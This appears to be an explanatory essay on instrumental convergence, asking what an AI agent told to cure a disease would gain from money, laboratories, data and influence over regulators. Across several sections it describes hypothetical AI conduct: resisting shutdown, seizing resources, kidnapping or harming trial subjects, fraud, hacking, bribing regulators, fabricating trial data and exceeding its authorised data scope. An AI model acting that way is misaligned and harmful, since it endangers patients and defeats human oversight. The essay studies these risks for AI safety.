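# Instrumental convergence for AI agents given goals like curing a disease

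## What is the argument, and why is curing a disease a common example?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or staying in operation. People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use it to predict some of a system's behavior while knowing very little about its final goal. Curing a disease has become one of the standard examples. Suppose someone tells a highly capable AI system to cure a disease and sets no limit on how. The system now has a reason to gather money, laboratories, patient data and influence over the officials who approve drugs, even though nobody told it to, because each of these makes a cure more likely.

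An *agent* here is anything that pursues a goal by choosing its actions. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) described an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. His description applies whether the system is built with neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. A program that picks compounds, orders tests on them, reads the results and picks again is an agent, but a program that takes a scan and prints the probability of a tumour is not.

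A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. For an agent whose final goal is to cure a disease, a DNA sequencer is instrumental, and so is the money to buy it. A cure can itself be instrumental, for example to a drug company that wants it for the profit. "Wants" here is shorthand for a pattern of choices. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for a similar reason in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), because it suggests a felt urge. He pointed out that filing a tax return serves many human goals, yet we would not normally say that people have a drive to do it.

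An *open-ended goal* is one that an agent can always advance further with more resources, so the work is never finished. A *bounded goal* has a stated finish, limit or penalty that makes further effort worthless to the agent. Curing a disease can be an open-ended goal, even though a cure looks like a finish. If the instruction is to make a cure as probable and as early as possible, one more trial always improves the odds a little, because nobody can be quite certain that a treatment works in every patient. "Test these forty compounds with the money in this account and report by June" is bounded, because a forty-first compound is worth nothing to the agent once the report is in.

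*Power* is the ability to bring about many different outcomes, whichever one you end up wanting. A patient with a prescription can get one drug. A health minister can get that drug and can also open trials, rewrite approval rules and move next year's budget from cancer to malaria. The minister has more power even in a year when both want the same drug. Money is the most familiar form of power, and its owner can decide later what to buy.

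### From a theorem to a tumour

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once speculated about a machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about how the prime numbers are distributed. He thought it might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs more efficiently. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) reports the remark secondhand, from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

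Minsky's story is a better model for the medical case than Bostrom's more famous paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that turns as much matter as it can into paperclips. That machine has an obvious reason never to stop, because every additional paperclip counts as a further success. A proof, like a cure, only has to be found once. The machine in Minsky's story seeks resources for the search, and nobody knows beforehand how long the search will take.

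Omohundro gave a general argument of this kind in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in early 2008). He predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His running example is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is turned off, so being turned off is very bad by its own standard, and it will act to prevent that. More computing power helps it play, so it will try to get more. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later statement on Omohundro's site, adds that the robot would want money for chess books and tutors.

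Omohundro argued that AI systems would seek resources because every computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources". Arbital's online explainer *Instrumental convergence* uses that sentence as its template for all convergent strategies. Omohundro added in the talk that such a system has no built-in concern for the people it hurts while getting resources.

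Omohundro also argued that, at the limit, a machine that can rewrite itself behaves as an *expected utility maximiser*, an agent that always takes the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will travel in circles, paying for each trip and never ending up better off. Competitors can profit from preferences like these, which puts anyone who has them under economic pressure, so the machine has a reason to remove them before they are exploited.

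Bostrom was less sure. He wrote that an agent loses little by having some incoherent beliefs if it rarely meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them, and it saves the effort of correcting them. The disagreement matters for the medical case because an agent that pursues a cure on and off, and stops when the work demands more resources, will not reliably gather everything that could help.

Bostrom's 2012 paper gave the idea its present name and its most quoted form. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. On its own, that thesis would make a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) very hard to predict, but the instrumental convergence thesis restores some predictability. It holds that several instrumental values are convergent, meaning that an agent with any of a great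 many final goals, in a great many circumstances, would be more likely to succeed if it had them. Bostrom concluded that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discussed five of them: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

He argued that a superintelligence that cared only about what happens in one small region of space would still have instrumental reasons to harvest resources from outside it, because it could use them to compute better ways of running the region and to build defences around it. By the same reasoning, an agent that cared only about the patients of one hospital could find a use for a whole continent's computers.

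The disease example entered the literature soon afterwards. In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, imagined a superintelligent system whose task is to cure cancer. The system must discover a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. The clause about harm protects only the person who receives the cure, so, as Soares observed, the task still does not rule out stealing resources, building many robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnapping test subjects.

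Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the textbook that preserved Minsky's remark, told a grimmer version in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Someone asks a future superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer, ideally as quickly as possible, because a person dies of the disease every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read all the biomedical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. David Thorstad reprints the passage in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

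### Why a disease

Curing disease was already a popular reason for building superintelligence before Soares and Russell asked what would happen if a machine pursued that goal. Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist who works on AI policy, recalls in Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* how often she has heard that AI is going to cure cancer, and that this is why someone must build superintelligence. The example also keeps the argument from depending on a wicked or silly goal. Readers can dismiss a paperclip factory as a goal nobody would be foolish enough to set, but few people would refuse to ask an AI to cure a disease.

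Curing a disease also suits the argument because it requires many things that a computer program doesn't contain. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* argues that turning intelligence into discoveries takes instruments, institutions and real-world data, and that greater intelligence can't make mice breed faster. In Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, Javorsky likewise names biology's complexity, poor data and misaligned incentives as bigger obstacles than a shortage of intelligence. Both pieces are meant to temper hopes of a quick cure, but the obstacles they describe also support the case for instrumental convergence. If thought alone were enough, an agent seeking a cure would have little reason to acquire anything beyond its own processors. Because it isn't enough, the agent has to get instruments, data and the cooperation of institutions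 from somewhere. How much each would help is a quantitative question, and the speed of biological processes limits how much some of them can.

### Two dangers in one story

The cancer stories combine two dangers. One is harm that follows because the goal left something out. In Russell's story, the instruction mentions a cure and speed but not consent, so the machine sacrifices everyone's health for a faster trial. Soares explained that this should happen often because the best solution to a problem tends to lie at the edge of what is possible, so a system that optimises for a few quantities will often push the others to extremes. If the objective counts only the time until a cure, the number of people the trials make ill has no weight, and nothing in the objective limits it. The problem remains even if the system is clever enough to work out what its makers meant. Soares noted that humans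 understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, yet they use contraceptives anyway.

The other danger is that an agent gathers resources because they help it achieve its goal. A fairly simple way to tell the two dangers apart is to ask whether an agent with an unrelated goal would have a reason to do the same thing. A machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis would have a great deal of use for money and computers, but none for eight billion people with tumours. Acquiring money is therefore a convergent instrumental goal, while giving people tumours is an instrumental goal that hardly any other agent would share.

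By that test, the famous passages are somewhat awkward illustrations of instrumental convergence, and they were mostly meant to illustrate the omission. Soares used his to introduce the problem of teaching machines what people value. Thorstad classifies Russell's as reward mis-specification, in which designers reward a system for a stand-in that can differ from what they care about. A later paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the cancer example in a discussion of resources, where the robotic laboratories fit better than the kidnapping.

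Filling in what the goal left out would change the agent's means but would not remove its reason to gather resources. Arbital's explainer includes the case of a benevolent superintelligence that wants a galaxy full of flourishing beings and can do somewhat more with somewhat more matter and energy. Similarly, an agent that perfectly understood what patients and their families want would still work faster with a second laboratory. Taylor (2016) offers a third medical case that shows where the line might fall. A research team uses an advanced system to plan the search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might well approve of a plan to rent computers for a broad search through possible remedies, but disapprove of a plan to multiply robotic laboratories. Both plans acquire resources for the same reason, which is the subject of instrumental convergence. The harm begins when the agent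 takes things that other people own, need or control.

### The argument, step by step

For a disease, with the assumptions out in the open, the argument goes like this.

1. An agent has one final goal, a cure for a particular disease, and the goal is open-ended: it sets no limit on method, spending or time.
2. With the means it already has, the agent is not certain to find a cure.
3. More money, laboratories and data, and more influence over regulators, would each raise the probability of a cure or bring it sooner.
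4. The agent is capable enough to recognise this and to find ways of getting them.
5. At least one of those ways costs the cure less than it gains for it, and no alternative that leaves the agent's resources as they are would serve the cure better.
6. The agent takes whichever option serves its final goal best.
7. So the agent will try to gain more money, laboratories, data or influence.
8. The same reasoning goes through for many other final goals, so agents with those goals will try to gain much the same things.

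The comparison in step 5 is easy to overlook. Arbital's explainer illustrates it with a traveller who could reach San Francisco on a $20,000 plane ticket. The ticket helps compared with staying at home, but a sensible traveller with other uses for the money would buy a $400 ticket instead. Similarly, an agent might not seek influence over a regulator even if that influence would help, because a well-prepared application might get the drug approved sooner and at less risk. The argument is stronger for very broad descriptions than for particular schemes, because "get more resources" covers so many possible plans that "get none" is unlikely to beat all of them.

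Writers differ over how often acquiring resources is worthwhile for an agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reason that resources can only add to an agent's freedom of action, so an agent will take them unless its goal gives it a specific reason not to. Bostrom's boldest claims concern a superintelligence without serious rivals, which could expand very easily. He allowed that acquiring resources may often not be worth the effort for agents that lack the technology to do it easily, and that the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power. An AI system set to work on a disease today would be in one of these weaker positions. Universities, hospitals, drug companies and governments already hold the laboratories and the data, and they would notice an attempt to steal them.

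Whether step 4 holds depends on the system. Arbital's explainer notes that to see more computing power as useful, a program needs some grasp that it is a program and does better with more of it. Training could also produce the behaviour with less understanding, if programmers add computing power, the system scores better, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to the addition. The explainer judged that the machine-learning systems of 2016 fell well short of showing any of this. Ten years later, whether systems show it has to be judged from what agents have done.

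### How much the argument would have to show

Bostrom's sentence contains an inference that depends on the word "implying". Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of the larger argument, splits that inference into separate claims and adds a stronger one.

*Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. For example, few people dispute that money would help to cure cancer, prove a theorem or win at chess. Several philosophers who write on AI risk define instrumental convergence as only this claim.

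*Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. This does not follow automatically from their usefulness. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, the head of a cancer institute might be able to fund a year of trials by defrauding the institute's insurers. The money would do exactly as much good as honest money, but most people in that post would not take it. The numbered argument depends heavily on the stipulation that a cure is the agent's *only* final goal. The dispute over Russell's example centres on whether a real AI system told to find a cure would be so single-minded.

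*Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue instrumentally useful things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, and the loss would be an existential catastrophe. Many people seek money, few rob banks to get it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks so few people seek such control partly because most find it unappealing, whatever their chances of getting it.

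He needs the third claim because of the conclusion some writers want to reach. In his draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow states the thesis modestly, as the claim that a wide range of ends have common means. Gallow then notes that Bostrom's 2014 book takes this as a reason to think existential catastrophe "the default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad sets out, includes several steps between the thesis and that conclusion. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will become feasible to build powerful, goal-directed AI systems, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. In his view, systems with the right objectives will be much harder to make than systems with the wrong ones that still look attractive to deploy. He expects that some of the faulty systems will seek power over people, that this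 will scale up until humanity has none left, and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe. Instrumental convergence supports the steps about the difficulty of getting objectives right and about the search for power. If the thesis is only that power is useful, those steps need other support.

The disease example can illustrate any of the three claims. An agent that notices it could do more with a larger grant illustrates Goal Realization. An agent that applies for the grant, buys hospital records and lobbies for quicker approvals illustrates Goal Pursuit, as do many medical charities. The catastrophic claim also requires showing that control over governments would give the agent something useful for finding a cure that it could not get more easily by asking, and that nothing else the agent values would hold it back.

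## What would money, laboratories, data and regulators do for an agent seeking a cure?

Step 3 of the argument is that money, laboratories, data and influence over regulators would each make a cure more likely or bring it sooner. How much each would help depends on what is holding up the search, which can stall for several different reasons. Simple arithmetic helps to distinguish them.

### The candidate model

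Suppose an agent is testing drug candidates against a disease, and each has an independent 5% chance of being a cure. The probability that all *n* candidates fail is 0.95^n, so the probability that at least one is a cure is 1 − 0.95^n.

| Candidates tested | Chance of a cure | Gain from testing one more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 3.0 percentage points |
| 20 | 64% | 1.8 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.03 |

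The last column is 0.05 × 0.95^n, because the next candidate matters only if all the earlier ones failed. The gain shrinks fast but never reaches zero. If testing has no downside for the agent, there is no deadline, and the agent treats no probability short of certainty as good enough, it will always prefer to test one more candidate.

After a hundred candidates, testing one more adds only about 0.03 percentage points to the chance of finding a cure, but even that can matter for a common disease. Stuart Russell's figure of one cancer death every 3.5 seconds comes to about nine million deaths a year. If a single cure could prevent all of them, the added chance would be worth about 2,700 lives a year on average, so an agent could reasonably want to run the 101st test.

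The 5% is illustrative. Roughly one in ten candidates that enter human trials win approval, and for cancer drugs the rate is nearer one in twenty, so 5% is reasonable for a candidate that has reached human trials. It would be far too high for a compound in an early laboratory screen. Approval is also a much lower bar than a cure. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work as a biologist, pointed out in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that the average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects.

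The assumption that candidates succeed or fail independently is shakier than the 5% estimate. Candidates for one disease often depend on the same theory of what causes it, and if the theory is wrong they all fail together. Suppose the theory has a 50% chance of being right, and each candidate has a 10% chance of working if it is right and no chance if it is wrong. Each candidate still has a 5% chance overall, but ten candidates now give a 33% chance of a cure instead of 40%, fifty give just under 50%, and the next thousand add almost nothing. Fifty more candidates from an unrelated theory with the same odds would raise the chance to about 75%, so an agent in this position should look for another theory. Alzheimer's research may have been in a similar position for years, since many failed drugs targeted one protein, beta-amyloid, whose exact role in the disease is still unsettled.

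In the model, money mostly buys more candidates, and laboratories let the agent test more of them at once. Data can raise the 5% or expose a bad theory, and regulators affect how long everyone waits.

### Money

Developing a drug costs so much that companies don't develop treatments for many diseases. The consulting firm Deloitte puts the average cost of taking a drug from discovery to launch at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $1.19 billion in 2010. Aylin Sertkaya and colleagues estimated a much lower mean of $879.3 million for the American market, including the costs of failures and capital, according to HealthDay's *Mean Cost of Bringing New Drug to U.S. Market Is $879.3 Million* (2024). Older estimates range from $314 million to $2.8 billion in 2018 dollars.

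Some of that spread comes from the data, much of which companies keep confidential, and some comes from the cost of capital that analysts assume. At 10.5% a year, the rate behind the $2.8 billion estimate, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71. Shortening development therefore also saves money.

A company weighs the cost of developing a drug against its likely sales. Deloitte, in *Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation* (2026), put the average forecast for a drug's sales in its best year at $598 million. A rare disease may have too few patients for sales near that level, even if the science is promising.

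Cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs, was in this position in the 1990s. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation gives its own account in *Our Venture Philanthropy Model*. Scientists it supported found the gene responsible in 1989, but in 1998 median predicted survival was still only 32 years and no company was developing a breakthrough drug for the underlying cause. Robert Beall, then the foundation's head, telephoned drug companies looking for a partner, and two called back. In 2000 the foundation put $40 million into Aurora Biosciences, whose robots could test thousands of compounds a day on cells in dishes. Nobody knew whether any compound would work. Aurora became part of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, and in 2012 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, approved Kalydeco, the first drug to treat the cause of the disease.

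The foundation had kept a right to royalties, which it sold to Royalty Pharma in 2014 for $3.3 billion. Scientific American's *Cystic Fibrosis Charity Sells Drug Rights to Pharma for $3.3 Billion* puts the foundation's total payments to Vertex at $150 million, and Fortune (2015) calculated a return of 22 times the outlay, the largest investment windfall any foundation had received.

The sale also gave the foundation more power, because cash can buy a trial, a clinic or a stake in a rival firm, while a royalty pays out only as long as one company's drugs keep selling. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation (2014) announced that it would spend the money on new therapies, care and the pursuit of a permanent cure.

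The foundation kept expanding its work after it succeeded. In 2019 the FDA approved Trikafta, which treats the cause of the disease in more patients than any earlier drug. That same year the foundation announced a $500 million research programme for the people the existing drugs could not help, because its goal was a cure for everyone with the disease. It sold its remaining royalties in 2020 for $575 million up front. It has since set up an incubator with a venture capital firm to build new companies, and it now invests more than $225 million a year in research and care. An organisation with one declared aim became richer and more ambitious each time it got closer to that aim. In Thorstad's terms this is Goal Pursuit, carried out lawfully and to the great benefit of patients.

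The candidate model can turn these sums into rough chances of success. If one success takes twenty candidates on average, Sertkaya's figure works out to about $44 million a candidate and Deloitte's to about $134 million. The $150 million that went to Vertex would then pay for one to three candidates, giving a 5% to 14% chance of success. The $3.3 billion would pay for 25 to 75, giving a 72% to 98% chance.

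The foundation did much better with its first $150 million than those odds suggest, probably because it already knew what caused the disease. *Are risks worth the rewards when nonprofits act like venture capitalists?*, a 2015 Washington Post article, quotes Louis DeGennaro, the head of a leukaemia charity, reminding other nonprofits that the cystic fibrosis gene was known before the foundation invested. He thought a charity that still has to work out the science should probably look for another method. Without a theory of the disease, extra money may only buy more drug candidates that fail for the same reason.

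An AI agent could raise money by the foundation's methods, by applying for grants or by selling a service. It could also raise money by theft or fraud. Running trials would give it a particularly tempting opportunity for insider dealing, because it would know that a drug had failed before the company's shareholders did. Lawful funding also carries risks for the cause. *Scientific American* reported worries that industry ties could bias the foundation's mission, and a charity that collects royalties gains when its own patients' insurers pay a high price for a drug.

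### Laboratories and computers

Money can't always speed up an experiment. Amodei notes that growing cells or waiting for a chemical reaction can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and human studies often take years. A second laboratory won't make cells divide faster, but it lets the agent run another experiment at the same time.

Suppose one laboratory can test five candidates at a time and each round takes a year. Testing fifty candidates would take ten years with one laboratory and one year with ten. The chance of finding a cure is 92% either way, but with ten laboratories patients may get the drug up to nine years earlier. However, an agent testing all fifty at once can't learn from the first five before choosing the next five. If the early results would have shown that the theory was wrong, most of the extra capacity is wasted.

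Biohub, the nonprofit that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan founded in 2016, is the closest human precedent for an organisation gathering laboratory capacity to cure disease. Its founders originally hoped to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century. Biohub (2025) announced that it would absorb the team of EvolutionaryScale, which builds AI models of biology. It also said it would expand its computing tenfold by 2028, to 10,000 GPUs, the processors that run such models.

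Biohub (2026) committed $500 million over five years to build the data for a predictive model of the human cell. Of that, $400 million goes to generating data and to better instruments, including microscopes that can image millions to billions of cells in living tissue. The other $100 million helps outside laboratories generate data. A good enough model would let scientists run many experiments on a computer, avoiding the delay of working with living cells. Axios' *Zuckerberg-backed Biohub bets $500M on AI biology* (2026) describes the plan as a bet that more data and computing will produce more useful models.

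Zuckerberg has said that his researchers don't ask for staff or space and "just want GPUs" (*Mark Zuckerberg says researchers at his philanthropy don't want more lab space*). In the same article, Chan called computing a new kind of lab space, much more expensive than benches for handling cells and chemicals. Their remarks describe well what individual researchers ask for, but the $400 million suggests that Biohub's managers think physical measurement is scarce too.

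Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued for far more computing in a September 2025 blog post. He wrote that with ten gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, AI might figure out how to cure cancer, or how to give every student on earth customised tutoring. If computing were short, people would have to choose between the two, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week.

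Altman's example is a clear case of instrumental convergence, because curing cancer and educating students are very different goals, yet he concluded that both need the same machines. It also shows why convergence can lead to conflict. Two agents with harmless, unrelated goals might both want the same ten gigawatts, and whatever one takes the other can't use. Altman's solution was to build more, which avoids the conflict as long as chips, electricity and land are easier to produce than to take.

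The post is weak evidence about cancer, because Altman wrote "maybe" and did not explain how ten gigawatts would lead to a cure. He also called more computing the key to more revenue, so OpenAI had a reason to want the machines whether or not they cured anything. The company does fund the medical aim, though: its nonprofit arm made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health, curing disease and making society resilient to AI. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) bases the case for infrastructure less on size and more on cost. The company argues that more work becomes worth doing as useful intelligence gets cheaper. Similarly, when tests get cheaper, an agent searching for a cure has reason to run more of them.

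An agent could get laboratory capacity lawfully by renting it from contract laboratories or applying for time at public facilities. ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence* lists the US Department of Energy's contributions to a joint effort with Biohub and the National Institutes of Health (NIH): supercomputers, a genome institute, powerful microscopes, and automated laboratories. An agent could also act unlawfully, for example by running calculations on hacked computers or ordering materials in a scientist's name without the scientist's knowledge.

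Human trials also need patients, and an agent can't create them. Deloitte reports that Phase III, the final and largest stage of trials, took 12% longer in 2024, and that several cancer programmes often compete for the same groups of patients. Two agents seeking different cancer drugs could therefore compete for the same people. An agent might find more volunteers honestly, by opening trials in towns that rarely have them, or it could mislead patients about the risks, which is a small and believable version of what goes wrong in Russell's story.

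### Data

More data could raise each candidate's 5% chance of success. If better data doubled that chance to 10%, ten candidates would give a 65% chance of a cure, slightly better than twenty candidates at 5%. The agent would save the cost of ten trials and could reuse the data on the next disease. A doubling is plausible, since drug candidates whose targets have support from human genetics have won approval at about twice the rate of others, or more.

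Amodei thinks biology lacks good data more than it lacks data in general. Scientists rarely have measurements that isolate one effect from the thousands of other things going on in a cell. He remembers collecting protein measurements without being able to tell which cells, or which part of the cell, the proteins had come from. Many biologists conclude that AI can analyse data better but can't improve the data itself. Amodei replies that an AI system able to design and direct experiments can improve it, so getting better data still depends on laboratories.

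UK Biobank is the best-known collection of patient data. Half a million British volunteers, aged 40 to 69 when they joined between 2006 and 2010, gave blood samples, measurements and permission to follow their health records. Researchers anywhere can apply to use the collection for health research in the public interest, and they pay a fee for access. Volunteers can withdraw. Building the collection took many years and a great deal of public trust, so an agent could not quickly create an equivalent, however much money it had, and would need access to existing data.

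Governments are now assembling data collections for AI to use. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) said that the health department would combine secure access to the nation's long-running health studies with chemical monitoring data and the Energy Department's computers to look for the causes of chronic disease. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) announced a $1.8 billion effort on October 7, 2026. That total includes more than $500 million the government had already spent on existing NIH datasets, which leaves about $1.3 billion for new work.

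Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, thinks current datasets are far too small. They cover hundreds of millions of cells, he says in CNA's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*, while an accurate model will need billions and eventually trillions. He hopes to fit decades of work into five years. If he is right about the data, more computing alone would not bring an agent much closer to a cure.

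Google DeepMind, the drug discovery firm Isomorphic Labs and Meta are together putting $300 million into the Biohub data, and Rives explained that commercial funders can work on the data before its public release. Their money buys early access, which gives them an advantage over rivals. An agent that only wanted patients cured would have less use for the head start, unless it thought it could use the data better than its rivals would.

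An agent could get data unlawfully, for example by using a hospital employee's stolen password or buying stolen records. It could also misuse data it holds legitimately. An agent's *scope* is the set of actions, tools, data and money that someone has authorised it to use. Suppose a research group has permission to study heart disease in a set of medical records, and its agent notices that the same records would help with Parkinson's. Using them for that would serve patients and require almost no extra resources, but it would be outside the agent's scope. This failure seems much more likely than theft, because the agent would already have the files.

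### Regulators

Regulators decide when a candidate drug may be tested in people and when doctors may prescribe it. The FDA aims to complete a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six, and for most new drugs those periods begin about two months after the application arrives. Human trials commonly take most of a decade. An agent that eliminated the standard review would therefore save about a year, while persuading the FDA to accept a smaller or shorter trial could save several.

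Influence over regulators would shorten the wait for a treatment that worked, and perhaps let the agent start human trials of some candidates that the FDA would otherwise have blocked. It would not make any candidate more likely to work.

Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows trials down, but he thinks much of the delay comes from drugs that barely work. As a rule of thumb, researchers need four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. When a treatment works very well, trials can be small and regulators move quickly. The mRNA vaccines for COVID won approval in nine months, although Amodei thinks two would have been possible. So an agent's most reliable way to speed up a regulator would be to bring it a very good drug, which requires no political skill.

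Drug companies have openly paid for faster reviews since 1992. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, a company pays the FDA a fee when it applies for approval. The agency uses the money to hire reviewers and commits to time limits in return. Before the law, reviews often took two years or more. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the agency and the industry negotiate the terms, and companies lobby hard over the details. The fees now pay for more than half of the FDA's work on human drugs. Critics worry that an agency may go easy on the companies that fund it, though the fee doesn't buy approval and the FDA keeps it even if it rejects the drug.

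AIDS activists changed the agency with much less money. In October 1988 members of ACT UP and other groups surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, demanding earlier access to experimental drugs for people who would die before an ordinary trial ended. Over the next few years activists taught themselves the science and won seats on committees that planned federal AIDS trials. In 1992 the FDA adopted accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious disease reach patients based on an early sign such as a rise in immune cells, while the company continues to test whether patients live longer. Activists were not solely responsible, since drug companies and politicians who favoured deregulation also wanted faster approvals.

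The FDA's demand for evidence turned out to be useful to some of the activists, who later changed their minds about speed. By the mid-1990s they were asking for larger trials, because patients had new drugs but little idea which ones would keep them alive.

How an agent would treat regulators depends on exactly what its goal is. If it wants patients cured, it gains nothing from a fraudulent approval for a drug that doesn't work, and it needs the information a careful trial would provide. It would still have a reason to get around a rule that delayed a drug it was already sure about, and an overconfident agent would be sure too early. If its makers instead measure its success by counting FDA approvals, an approval won by deception counts as much as one for a drug that works. The agent could then bribe a reviewer or invent trial patients. It could also write thousands of letters from sufferers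 who don't exist, which would be easy for a language model and hard for an official to spot.

### How far intelligence could replace the rest

An agent that could find a cure by reasoning would need less of everything else. Amodei's essay considers how far that might go. He imagines a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. It has no body, but it can order materials, direct experiments and control laboratory equipment through a computer. He uses the economic idea of marginal returns to ask how much its intelligence would add. More intelligence may add little to a science that is short of data, just as more pilots add little to an air force that is short of planes.

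He lists five factors that could limit progress. The speed of the physical world, the supply of data and the complexity of living things apply most directly to biology. A fourth, which he calls constraints from humans, covers laws, habits and governments, and it matters most once clinical trials begin. The fifth is the laws of physics, which intelligence can't change. Curing cancer may therefore take a minimum amount of time that greater intelligence can't reduce.

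Over a longer period he expects intelligence to find ways around several of these limits. It could invent laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, build instruments that collect better data, improve the clinical trial system, or help create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy.

His evidence comes from the history of biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, compressing 50 to 100 years of medical progress into five to ten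 years. He doubts that a century of progress could happen in one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

This history complicates the argument that a cure-seeking agent would gather resources. Amodei observes that the successful projects were often scrappy or afterthoughts, and seldom the best funded. If ingenuity matters that much, a very capable agent might make most of the progress it needs with a modest laboratory, and a second billion dollars might not help enough to justify the effort of acquiring it.

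But most of the detours Amodei describes require resources of their own. Someone has to build the new instruments. An agent that helped to create a new jurisdiction for clinical trials would exercise more political influence than most drug companies ever attempt. He adds the qualifier "within ethical limits" and says that an aligned AI, one whose aims fit with ours, would not want to break laws or harm people. An agent with a cure as its only final goal would see the same ways around the obstacles but would not have that restriction.

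Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* replies to Amodei and accepts his list of bottlenecks. Condensing decades of biology into a few years would need much faster experiments and better datasets, so the essay looks for ways to get both for cell research and does not cover clinical trials.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay about the dangers of AI, Amodei repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI and says that this is the level that raises concerns for civilisation. The system he hopes will cure most diseases is therefore also the one he worries about. He wrote in 2024 that it could arrive as early as 2026, and his five-to-ten-year medical forecast starts from its arrival, so the forecast can't yet be checked against results.

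Companies' current spending fits Amodei's list of bottlenecks better than it fits the hope that computing will be enough. CNA reports that Anthropic has added a wet lab, a laboratory for handling real cells and chemicals, and that the OpenAI Foundation has started a grant programme of more than $125 million for biological and medical datasets. Both organisations already have some of the most capable AI in the world, but they are paying for things it can't supply. Across the drug industry, Deloitte says that AI has not yet reduced research costs or sped up development, and has probably added to the cost of each drug. It blames companies for using AI only in isolated parts of their work, whereas Amodei describes a system that would do nearly everything a biologist does.

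## Do the mathematical results on power-seeking cover this case?

Several researchers have tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence instead of arguing for it with stories. Their theorems mostly concern the last step of the argument, that the same reasoning applies to many other final goals. In the disease example we already know the final goal, so a result about unknown goals may add less than it seems to. The theorems are still worth following closely because we can compare their exact conditions with a real laboratory or budget.

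### Regions and cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the world as a set of regions. At each step the agent picks one action in every region, which changes that region's state. Some actions need resources, and the agent can't use the same resource in two regions at once. Actions can also use up resources or produce new ones. Resources include energy, matter and technology, since owning a machine makes new actions possible. The agent can always do nothing, which uses no resources. It assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total.

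An agent is *indifferent* to a region if it values every possible state of that region equally. An agent that cares only about curing Parkinson's would be indifferent to a laboratory across the road that studies crop diseases, so one might expect it to leave that laboratory alone.

Whether the results cover this case depends on whether there is what the authors call a *cheap lunch*, a way of using a region that returns all the resources it takes and yields something extra. Their example is a solar panel, which takes energy to make and later returns it. Read literally, though, their definition requires every step to return what it used, so a panel qualifies only if one step is long enough to cover both building it and recovering the energy.

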